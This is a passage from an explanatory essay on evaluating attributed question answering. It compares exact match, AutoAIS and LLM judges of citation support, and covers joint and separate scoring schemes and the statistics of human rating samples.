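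This bias did little harm to the ranking because most of the BM25 systems also had low human ratings. It widened the gap between good and bad systems, which may have helped the correlation reach 0.96. But a bias of four points could reverse the order of a good BM25 system and a slightly worse GTR system.

### Using AutoAIS to choose the citation

Bohnet and colleagues tested two variants that used AutoAIS to choose passages. The inference model scored the 50 retrieved passages, and the system cited the highest-scoring one. The human rating rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for the best retrieve-then-read system and by 3.4 points for the best post-hoc system.

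The better citations may account for more of the retrieve-then-read gain than those figures suggest. Exact match rose from 41.1 to 53.3, so the answers also changed. RTR-12, whose reader saw all 50 passages, also scored 53.3. If the new version gave the same answers as RTR-12, its human rating should be compared with RTR-12's 63.3%, and choosing passages by AutoAIS added about eight points.

Both systems improved, but humans rated them lower than their automatic scores would predict, given the pattern among the other systems. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this to noise in AutoAIS's scores for single answers. Picking the highest of 50 noisy scores favours passages that the model overrates. Suppose none of the 50 passages supports an answer, and the model has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about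 40%. The system would cite a wrongly accepted passage, and AutoAIS would count the answer as supported.

For this reason, Bohnet and colleagues left the AutoAIS scores for these two versions out of their results table and judged the versions by human ratings alone. They recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development, but only if the systems don't use it themselves.

### Longer answers and specialist questions

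In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested AutoAIS on harder material. They recruited 484 people with formal training and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields, including medicine, law and music. The experts wrote questions from their own work, and six systems answered them in several sentences with citations. The same experts then judged whether the cited evidence completely supported each sentence.

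In the table, precision is the share of AutoAIS-accepted sentences that the experts found supported. Recall is the share of expert-supported sentences that AutoAIS accepted. The last two columns give the results after Malaviya and colleagues trained the inference model further on some of the experts' judgements. Sphere is a fixed collection of web pages.

| System | Precision | Recall | Precision, further training | Recall, further training |
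|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, citing web addresses from memory | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Retrieve-then-read, Google search | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Retrieve-then-read, Sphere | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Post-hoc, Google search | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Post-hoc, Sphere | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

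AutoAIS's recall depends heavily on the system's design, whereas a recall that was equally low for every system would do little harm to a ranking. Suppose experts found 60% of the sentences supported in each of the two systems that used Google search. At the recall rates in the table, AutoAIS would correctly accept 44% of all sentences from the retrieve-then-read system but only 10% from the post-hoc one. A developer relying on AutoAIS would see a large difference in quality between two systems that the experts rated equally.

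Some of the rejected sentences depend on background knowledge. One answer recommends baking soda or calcium carbonate for raising the pH of acidic water. The source recommends alkalis and names baking soda but not calcium carbonate. An expert accepted the sentence because they knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali, but AutoAIS rejected it. Others combine facts from two sources, neither of which fully supports the sentence alone. Attributed question answering avoids this second problem by allowing only one passage, and most of its answers are short.

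AutoAIS may still be poor at catching unsupported sentences despite its high precision. If experts find most sentences supported, even a poor scorer will usually be right when it accepts one. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by sampling equal numbers of supported and unsupported sentences from ExpertQA. The AutoAIS model accepted about 45% of the supported sentences and 36% of the unsupported ones, so its precision was only 56%. After further training on AttributionBench's examples, it accepted 77% of the supported sentences and 60% of the unsupported ones. The gain in recall that Malaviya and colleagues found may therefore partly come from accepting more sentences of both kinds.

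AttributionBench combines human judgements from seven datasets in this balanced form. The table gives results for the four datasets that also supplied training examples. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers, and random guessing would score about 50. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The last column shows results for GPT-3.5 after training on about 13,000 examples.

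| Dataset | AutoAIS model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (Bohnet and colleagues' short answers) | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| LFQA (long explanations) | 80.4 | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (answers from search engines) | 68.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 |
| ExpertQA | 54.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |

Neither the larger models nor further training helped on the short answers. Training the AutoAIS model on the same examples raised its score on Stanford-GenSearch from 68.5 to 81.8 but lowered it on AttributedQA from 85.2 to 83.4, a drop of about four answers.

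Li and colleagues read 321 of the errors made by GPT-3.5 without the extra training. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. For example, it accepted that a man "became a traitor" to a party because the source suggested that he had fallen out of favour with the regime. More detailed prompts mostly replaced one kind of error with the other, since stricter prompts also led the model to reject more supported claims.

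Another 27% of the errors arose because the human annotators had seen more than the model, such as the whole web page instead of an extract, or because the claim and extract were too unclear to judge support. In one case, the source gave only the surname "Pickler", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that Kellie Pickler won a season of *Dancing with the Stars* while the annotators rejected it. Rashkin and colleagues' raters had disagreed with the researchers over a similar problem with "mayer", so some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

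Automatic scorers are particularly weak at recognising partial support. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, generated about 161,000 training and test examples from databases of facts, so they could create partial support by deleting a single necessary fact from the evidence. In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage only lists him in the cast. All 25 automatic scorers they tested recognised such cases poorly. After training on these examples, most of the language models exceeded an F1 of 90% in every category, though the test questions were generated in the same way as the training examples.

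### Eight scorers and no general winner

Ding and colleagues used the same four datasets to ask whether a scorer that works well on one also works well on the others. They measured this with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. If *P* is the set of supported answers, *N* the set of unsupported ones and *q* the score,

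AUROC = (1 / |*P*||*N*|) × Σ over *i* in *P* and *j* in *N* of ([*qᵢ* > *qⱼ*] + ½[*qᵢ* = *qⱼ*])

where |*P*| and |*N*| are the sizes of the two sets. Suppose two supported answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The supported answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. No threshold is involved, so a scorer with a high AUROC can still produce a misleading average if its threshold is too high or too low.

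The table shows four of the eight scorers. BERTScore compares two texts using BERT's numerical representations of their words. MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | RoBERTa inference model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
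| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The RoBERTa model was the best of the eight on short answers but little better than chance on the long explanations in LFQA. It works the same way as AutoAIS but is much smaller and was trained differently. Ding and colleagues did not test the AutoAIS model, which did reasonably well on LFQA in AttributionBench, so RoBERTa's poor result on LFQA is weak evidence about AutoAIS.

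The collapse may be due to LFQA's long evidence, which averages 321 words, although letting the model read twice as much text at once made no difference. Long answers alone don't explain it. HAGRID also has long answers, but its evidence consists of short quotations, and the RoBERTa model had the highest AUROC of the eight there, at 0.80.

No scorer was close to the best on all four datasets. MiniCheck had the smallest average shortfall, at 0.044. Ding and colleagues also tried choosing the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applying it to the fourth. The chosen scorer fell short of the best one for that dataset by an average of 0.172, a larger shortfall than from using the RoBERTa model throughout. A scorer's results on other datasets are therefore a weak guide for a developer with a new type of question.

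### Language models as judges of support

An LLM judge of support reads the cited passage, unlike a judge that compares an answer with a reference. Ding and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to rate support from 0 to 1 on samples of 120 answers from each dataset. Its AUROC was 0.92 on AttributedQA, 0.88 on LFQA, 0.79 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.73 on ExpertQA. Its performance did not collapse as the RoBERTa model's did, and on ExpertQA it did much better than the best of the eight scorers, which reached 0.62.

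However, the judge cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers and could give different ratings when rerun. It also failed to return a usable rating for 72 of the 480 answers. Giving these a neutral 0.5 lowers its AUROC by two or three points in each dataset, to 0.71 on ExpertQA. BERTScore had a higher AUROC than the judge on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, but it was tested on the full datasets and the judge only on samples.

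In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 answers as supported or not. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between either model and the human labels. Opus 4.8 matched the human labels on 93% of AttributedQA answers but 58% of ExpertQA answers, and GPT-5.4 matched them on 88% and 63%. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because they may make the same mistakes.

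A similar concern applies when a model judges its own output. Yue and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate when judging answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but they warn that the result may have been biased because New Bing ran on GPT-4.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* reports the largest comparison of people with an LLM judge, covering 45 systems. NIST assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence gave it full, partial or no support. They chose the same grade for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Agreement by chance would be about 34%, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. On another 4,165 sentences, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, perhaps because the grade influenced them.

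The assessors found no support for 35% of the sentences they judged without help, while GPT-4o found none for 18%. Yet the two ranked the systems similarly (τ above 0.79). The straight-line formula predicts this pattern when a judge is similarly lenient towards all systems.

Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the NIST assessors without seeing either grade. Among those from the unassisted condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time. Assessors sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. One found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or graded a claim as partially supported when it only shared the passage's theme.

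Only one person re-examined the disagreements, so the study can't establish that GPT-4o was more accurate overall. It does suggest that agreement with human labels can understate an automatic judge's accuracy, because the assessors' errors lower its score, just as an incomplete list of reference answers lowers a system's exact-match score.

### Where automatic scores can replace raters

For short answers with a single cited passage, AutoAIS is a much better substitute for human ratings than exact match. It is most reliable when scores are averaged over many questions and the systems do not use AutoAIS to choose their citations. Even then, human ratings are needed to confirm a gap of a few points between systems with different retrievers. Judging by AttributionBench, a single AutoAIS verdict on a short answer is wrong about 15% of the time, which is too often to rely on when deciding whether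 to show a user a particular answer.

For other kinds of answer, developers first need to compare the scorer with human labels on their own data, as Ding and colleagues recommend. They should do this separately for each system design, because AutoAIS's recall in ExpertQA was 0.38 overall but ranged from 0.02 to 0.74 across designs. Short answers from current systems also need a new check, because the favourable results for AttributedQA in all three studies rest on the same human ratings from 2022, and today's models may make errors that did not appear in the answers rated then.

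## What the divergence implies for benchmark design

Bohnet and colleagues conclude from the 0.45 correlation that reference answers and string matching have limits as a basis for future research. They stop short of telling benchmark builders to abandon reference answers, but much of their discussion points that way. Written out in full, the argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. People who ask factual questions need answers they can check.
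2. Exact match doesn't measure whether they can check an answer.
3. Nobody can complete the lists of reference answers, so longer lists won't solve the problem.
4. Human raters can measure whether a cited passage supports an answer.
5. Benchmarks should therefore replace reference answers with ratings of support.

### Testing the argument

Whether an answer has to be checkable depends on what the benchmark is for. Developers also want to know how much a model learned in training, and a model that answers from memory has no source to cite. Haas and colleagues designed SimpleQA Verified for this purpose and run it without search tools. With tools, models get nearly every question right, so the test no longer shows which are better. Bohnet and colleagues accept that tests without sources are a convenient way to measure language models, but consider the task incomplete from a user's point of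 view.

The claim that exact match doesn't measure whether readers can check an answer is the hardest to dispute, because the score never uses the citation. The best counterargument is that a better retriever tends to raise both exact-match and human attribution scores, but exact match still can't distinguish systems such as RTR-11 and RTR-12, which give the same answers with different citations.

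A complete list would have to include every acceptable pair of answer and passage. If a question has three valid answers, each with four common wordings and five supporting paragraphs, there are already 60 such pairs. An incomplete list can still rank systems correctly if its gaps affect them all equally. An LLM judge can make up for missing wordings, but not for missing answers such as "China".

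Human ratings do measure support, but they take a long time to collect. Rating one system takes about 100 hours, so a developer who tries 20 versions would need about 2,000. The results are also harder to repeat, because a new group of raters may be stricter than the last, while rerunning the exact-match script on the same answers gives the same figure. Exact-match scores on NQ-Open go back to 2019, but most of the older systems have no ratings to compare with. Bohnet and colleagues published all their systems' outputs and ratings, so a later team could have its own raters judge some of the old answers and check whether the two groups apply the same standard.

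Even if all four premises hold, they don't show that ratings should *replace* reference answers. A source can be wrong, and AIS raters don't judge whether it is trustworthy. In Choi and colleagues' retail test, about a quarter of all answers were supported but incorrect. Without reference answers, the benchmark would not have detected these errors. The risk is probably greater for a system that can cite any page on the web, because it has more chances to find an unreliable page that agrees with a wrong answer.

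A system can also raise its support score by giving answers that are easy to support. If asked who voices Marge Simpson, it could reply "an actress" and easily find a supporting passage. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested an extreme version of this on ASQA's ambiguous questions. They returned a retriever's top-ranked passage, or just its first two sentences, as the answer and cited that passage.

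| Response | Sentences supported | Reference answers included | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Whole top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| First two sentences of the passage | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Both kinds of copying score about 25 points higher than ChatGPT on support alone. The fluency score detects the first kind because the response is far longer than a human answer, but only comparison with the reference answers detects the second. Benchmark designers therefore have good reason to add a measure of support, but they still need to measure whether the answer is right.

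### Joint scores

One way to combine the two is to give credit only when both the answer and the evidence are right. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, applied this rule to eleven datasets, including Natural Questions. Each reference answer comes with one or more sets of Wikipedia pages that contain the evidence for it. If a set has *R* pages and *r* of them are among the system's top *R* retrieved pages, its R-precision is *r*/*R*. The system gets the value for its best set, and the joint score is

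KILT-EM = (100 / *n*) × Σᵢ [answer *i* matches a reference and its R-precision is 1]

For most Natural Questions items, one page is enough, so the system has to rank a listed page first. Of the three systems in the table, BERT + DPR extracts its answer from a retrieved passage, while the other two generate theirs. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

| System | Exact match | KILT-EM | Matches that keep their credit |
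|---|---|---|---|
| BERT + DPR | 38.64 | 31.99 | 83% |
| BART + DPR | 41.27 | 30.06 | 73% |
| RAG | 44.39 | 32.69 | 74% |

BART + DPR scores higher than BERT + DPR on exact match but lower on the joint score. A likely reason is that BERT takes its answer from one page and moves that page to the top of the ranking, which raises R-precision from 54.3 to 60.7. Both gaps are under three points on a test set of roughly 1,400 questions, so the reversal could be due to chance.

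KILT-EM relies on lists of both answers and evidence, and either list can be incomplete. Petroni and colleagues paid crowdworkers to look for more evidence pages and added a passage if at least two of three workers found it sufficient. This raised the average from 1 to 1.57 pages per question, but the workers' agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.3). A correct answer with a good but unlisted page still scores zero. The score can also be too high, because a system gets credit for the right page even if it points to the wrong paragraph.

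Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, use a joint score that relies less on a fixed list of evidence. Their 1,897 questions are about 711 PDF documents, which models see as page images. A model has to answer and draw boxes around the text, tables or figures that support its answer. An LLM judge grades the answer from 0 to 5 and, separately, how well the boxed evidence supports it. Recall is the share of the crucial evidence that the model's boxes cover. An item counts as crucial if a strong model can no longer answer when the researchers hide it. A box covers an item if their overlap is at least half the total area of the two. The score, called strict attributed accuracy (SAA), gives a point if

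answer grade ≥ 4 and (support grade ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

The "or" means a model can earn the point with good evidence that isn't on the list, as long as the judge recognises it. The table lists the four models with the highest answer grades, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Model | Answer grade | SAA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
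| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |

These models are within three points of one another on answers and almost 60 points apart on the joint score. Across all 20 models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.69. This correlation probably overstates how well answer quality predicts citation quality, since a good answer is one of the conditions for SAA. The answer column is an average of grades, so the gap between the columns is not the share of correct answers with bad citations.

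Ma and colleagues found that imprecisely drawn bounding boxes caused only 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model, while citing the wrong page or the wrong item caused 35% to 52%. Most of the other failures were wrong answers.

### Separate scores

A joint score of zero doesn't tell a developer whether to fix the answer or the citation. Gao and colleagues' benchmark, called ALCE, keeps the two apart. It covers longer answers that may cite several passages. For ASQA, it measures correctness with that dataset's own STR-EM score. Citation quality has two parts, both judged by the inference model behind AutoAIS:

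- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without help. No citation earns credit if the sentence as a whole lacks support.

In human checks, the automatic verdict was right for 85.1% of sentences and 77.6% of citations. Citation precision is harder to judge automatically because the inference model can't recognise partial support, so it can penalise a passage that supports half a sentence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) raises a related problem with recall, since a sentence often makes several claims, which are harder to judge together than one at a time.

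Separate scores can show a trade-off that a single ranking would hide. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, Gao and colleagues compared ChatGPT using retrieved passages with ChatGPT answering from memory, with citations added afterwards. The version that answered from memory included more of the key claims from human-written answers (18.6% vs. 12.0%) but had lower citation recall (15.5% vs. 51.1%). Which version is better depends on whether the user intends to check the answer.

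Separate averages for answers and citations don't show how often a good answer and a good citation occur together. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, tested a small Qwen model on 7,405 HotpotQA questions and reported 53.5% answer accuracy and a citation score of 71.6%. They argue that merging the two would hide cases in which the model finds the right evidence but gets the answer wrong. Their citation score compares the titles of cited and expected documents, with partial credit. If it were the share of questions with correct citations, the share with both a correct answer and correct citations could be anywhere from 25% to 54%. Publishing the number of responses in each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong citations would show the actual share, and readers could calculate separate or joint scores from the same table.

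### One set of answers under four scores

The invented example below gives those counts for three systems that each answered the same 100 questions.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference, supported | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| Matches a reference, not supported | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Doesn't match, supported | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Doesn't match, not supported | 35 | 25 | 40 |

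Suppose people then read the supported answers that don't match a reference and find 10 of System A's, 25 of System B's and 10 of System C's correct. Some differ from the reference only in wording, like "Julie Kavner", and others are more up to date, like "2018" for Clemson. Assume all the matching answers are correct.

| Score | System A | System B | System C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50 | 35 | 45 | A |
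| Support alone | 40 | 70 | 55 | B |
| Exact match and support | 25 | 30 | 40 | C |
| Correct according to people, and supported | 35 | 55 | 50 | B |

System A ranks first on exact match, even though half of its matching answers have useless citations. System B ranks first on support alone, but 15 of its supported answers are wrong. Requiring an exact match as well as support removes those 15, along with 25 good answers missing from the references, and System C then ranks first. A joint score therefore repeats the errors of the correctness test it includes. KILT-EM uses exact match, so it would give "Julie Kavner" no credit however good the citation.

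### Getting more from each human rating

Reusing human ratings would save raters time. Bohnet and colleagues suggest treating their published ratings as a cache. When a new system gives an answer and passage that raters have already judged for the same question, researchers can reuse the stored rating. If this happened for 600 of 1,000 questions, raters would judge only the other 400, taking about 40 hours instead of 100.

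The savings depend on how closely a new system resembles the old ones. If a system searched a newer copy of Wikipedia, few of its passages would be in the cache. The missing pairs would still need to be rated, because counting them as unsupported would recreate the problem of incomplete references, and leaving them out would test the new system only where it behaves like its predecessors. Bohnet and colleagues also suggest using the stored ratings to train a better automatic scorer.

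Another approach is to score many answers automatically and use a small human sample to correct the result. Saad-Falcon, Khattab and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, do this with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average automatic verdict on the unrated answers + average of (human verdict − automatic verdict) on the rated answers

Suppose an automatic scorer accepts 61% of 3,000 unrated answers. On another 300 answers, human raters accept 192 and the scorer accepts 180. The difference is 12/300, or 4 points. Adding it to 61% gives an estimated human acceptance rate of 65%.

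The margin of error depends on how often the scorer and the raters disagree. If they disagree on 44 of the 300 answers, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the 300 human ratings alone. In that case, the 3,000 automatic verdicts add about as much information as 100 more human-rated answers. If they disagree on only 16, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, which would take about 900 answers to reach with human ratings alone.

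Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested their method on two sets of AIS ratings, using 200 human labels for each. On the Wizard of Wikipedia chats, their judge classified only 62.5% of responses correctly, but the corrected estimate of the share supported was 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%. On news summaries, the corrected estimate was 83.5% and the true share was 85.9%. They left out QReCC, the set closest to open-domain question answering.

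They also report needing 78% fewer human labels than a conventional evaluation, with nine artificial systems sharing 300 labels instead of using 150 each, or 1,350 in total. The artificial systems contained known proportions of good and bad examples, and the labels recorded whether passages and answers were relevant, not whether the passages supported the answers. Sharing a correction works only if the judge makes similar errors on every system. AutoAIS underrates systems that use BM25 more than those that use GTR, so a correction based on GTR systems would leave a BM25 system's score about four points too low. Each type of system therefore needs its own human sample.

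### How many questions to rate

When 65% of a system's answers to 1,000 rated questions are supported, as with RTR-10, the standard error of that score is about 1.5 percentage points. If two systems answer separate random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.2 points. A measured lead of 3 points is therefore compatible with anything from a deficit of about 1 point to a lead of about 7.

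Adding questions reduces the margin of error slowly, and it takes about 1,900 questions per system to bring it down to 3 points. Even then, a study would miss a true 3-point difference about half the time. Reducing that to one time in five would take about 4,000 questions.

It is cheaper to give both systems the same questions. Some questions are easy for both and others are hard for both, and these no longer affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number of questions on which only the first system's answer is supported, and *c* the number on which only the second's is. The difference between the systems is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

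√{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*}

Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions, and 100 are answered successfully only by the first system and 70 only by the second. The first system leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 5.5, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Sharing questions reduces the standard error less when the systems succeed on different ones. If the counts were 215 and 185, the standard error would be 2.0 points, almost as high as with separate samples. Using the same raters for both systems also helps, because general leniency then raises both scores.

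The significance tests that Bohnet and colleagues report match the formula for separate samples. If the systems all answered the same 1,000 questions, as their description suggests, a paired test on the published ratings could detect smaller gaps. RTR-10's lead of 2.2 points over RTR-12, for example, would be statistically significant if the raters' verdicts on the two systems differed on fewer than about 13% of questions.

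Benchmark designers could also spread their ratings over more questions. With 5,000 ratings, they could collect three verdicts on each of about 1,670 questions instead of five on each of 1,000. This would lower the standard error from 1.5 to 1.2 points, though each majority verdict would be less reliable.

### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks have mostly kept reference answers but changed how they compare responses with them. In SimpleQA Verified, an LLM judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It ignores extra details unless they contradict the reference, and a response that lists several guesses must give one as its final answer. Many numerical references now include an accepted range. For the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is marked correct.

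The final score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly. This gives some credit for declining to guess. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 96.9% and answered 27.8% correctly. Their final scores were nearly equal, at 28.3 and 28.2. Models don't have to cite sources.

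*The FACTS Leaderboard* scores knowledge and support on different questions. One part tests what models can answer from memory, another tests them with search, a third uses questions about images, and a fourth checks whether long responses stick to a supplied document. LLM judges grade all four parts, and the overall score is the average. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have almost the same average, 52.0 and 51.3, but o3 scores 57.1 on memory and 36.2 on sticking to the document, while Claude scores 30.6 and 62.1. Across the 15 models in the published table, the correlation between the memory and document scores is about 0.33, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

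The fourth part updates a benchmark described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). Its prompt supplies the document, so the model doesn't have to find a source. No part of the suite tests a single short answer for both attribution and correctness, as Bohnet and colleagues do with raters and reference answers.

Benchmarks for answers with citations more often score both correctness and support. *FineRef* (2026), which trains models to correct their citations, still uses ALCE's correctness and citation scores. It adds a measure of how much correct information in the response comes from the retrieved passages, to exclude facts the model may have memorised. *RAGentA* (2025) uses the scoring of the LiveRAG contest, in which an LLM judge grades correctness from −1 to 2 and support from −1 to 1. On 500 questions, its system and a simpler one both scored 0.83 for correctness after rounding,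 so a test of correctness alone would have shown almost no improvement. For support, its system scored 0.70 and the simpler one 0.64.

| Benchmark | How it scores answers | How it scores evidence | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | LLM judge and stored answer | Doesn't score it | – |
| FACTS | LLM judges | LLM judges, on separate questions | Average of four parts |
| ALCE | Stored short answers or claims | Inference model | Separate scores |
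| LiveRAG | LLM judge and stored answer | LLM judge | Separate scores |
| CiteVQA | LLM judge and stored answer | LLM judge or listed evidence | Credit only if both are right |

None of the five relies on people to rate each new system, so their evidence scores are only as good as the automatic judges. These judges are much less dependable on long or specialist answers than on the short ones in Bohnet and colleagues' study.

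### Where exact match still works

Exact match remains useful when the wording of the answer is fixed. Identifiers and small counts must be exactly right, and Haas and colleagues allow no margin for 89 of the 201 numerical answers they classified. A program can check these without an LLM judge if the system gives the bare answer in an agreed format.

Exact match also suits repeated tests of one system during development. If each version answers in the same style, exact match will reject mostly the same correct answers each time, so a sudden drop is a quick sign that something has broken. A rise is harder to interpret because, as PaLM's results suggest, the model may only have learned to phrase its answers as the annotators did.

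Exact match may be the only score researchers can use to compare a new system with published results on NQ-Open. They can report it and have people or an LLM judge check the answers it marks wrong, which would show how much of the difference in scores comes from wording. If the system cites sources, they would also need to rate a sample of its citations, because checking the answers doesn't show whether the cited passages support them.
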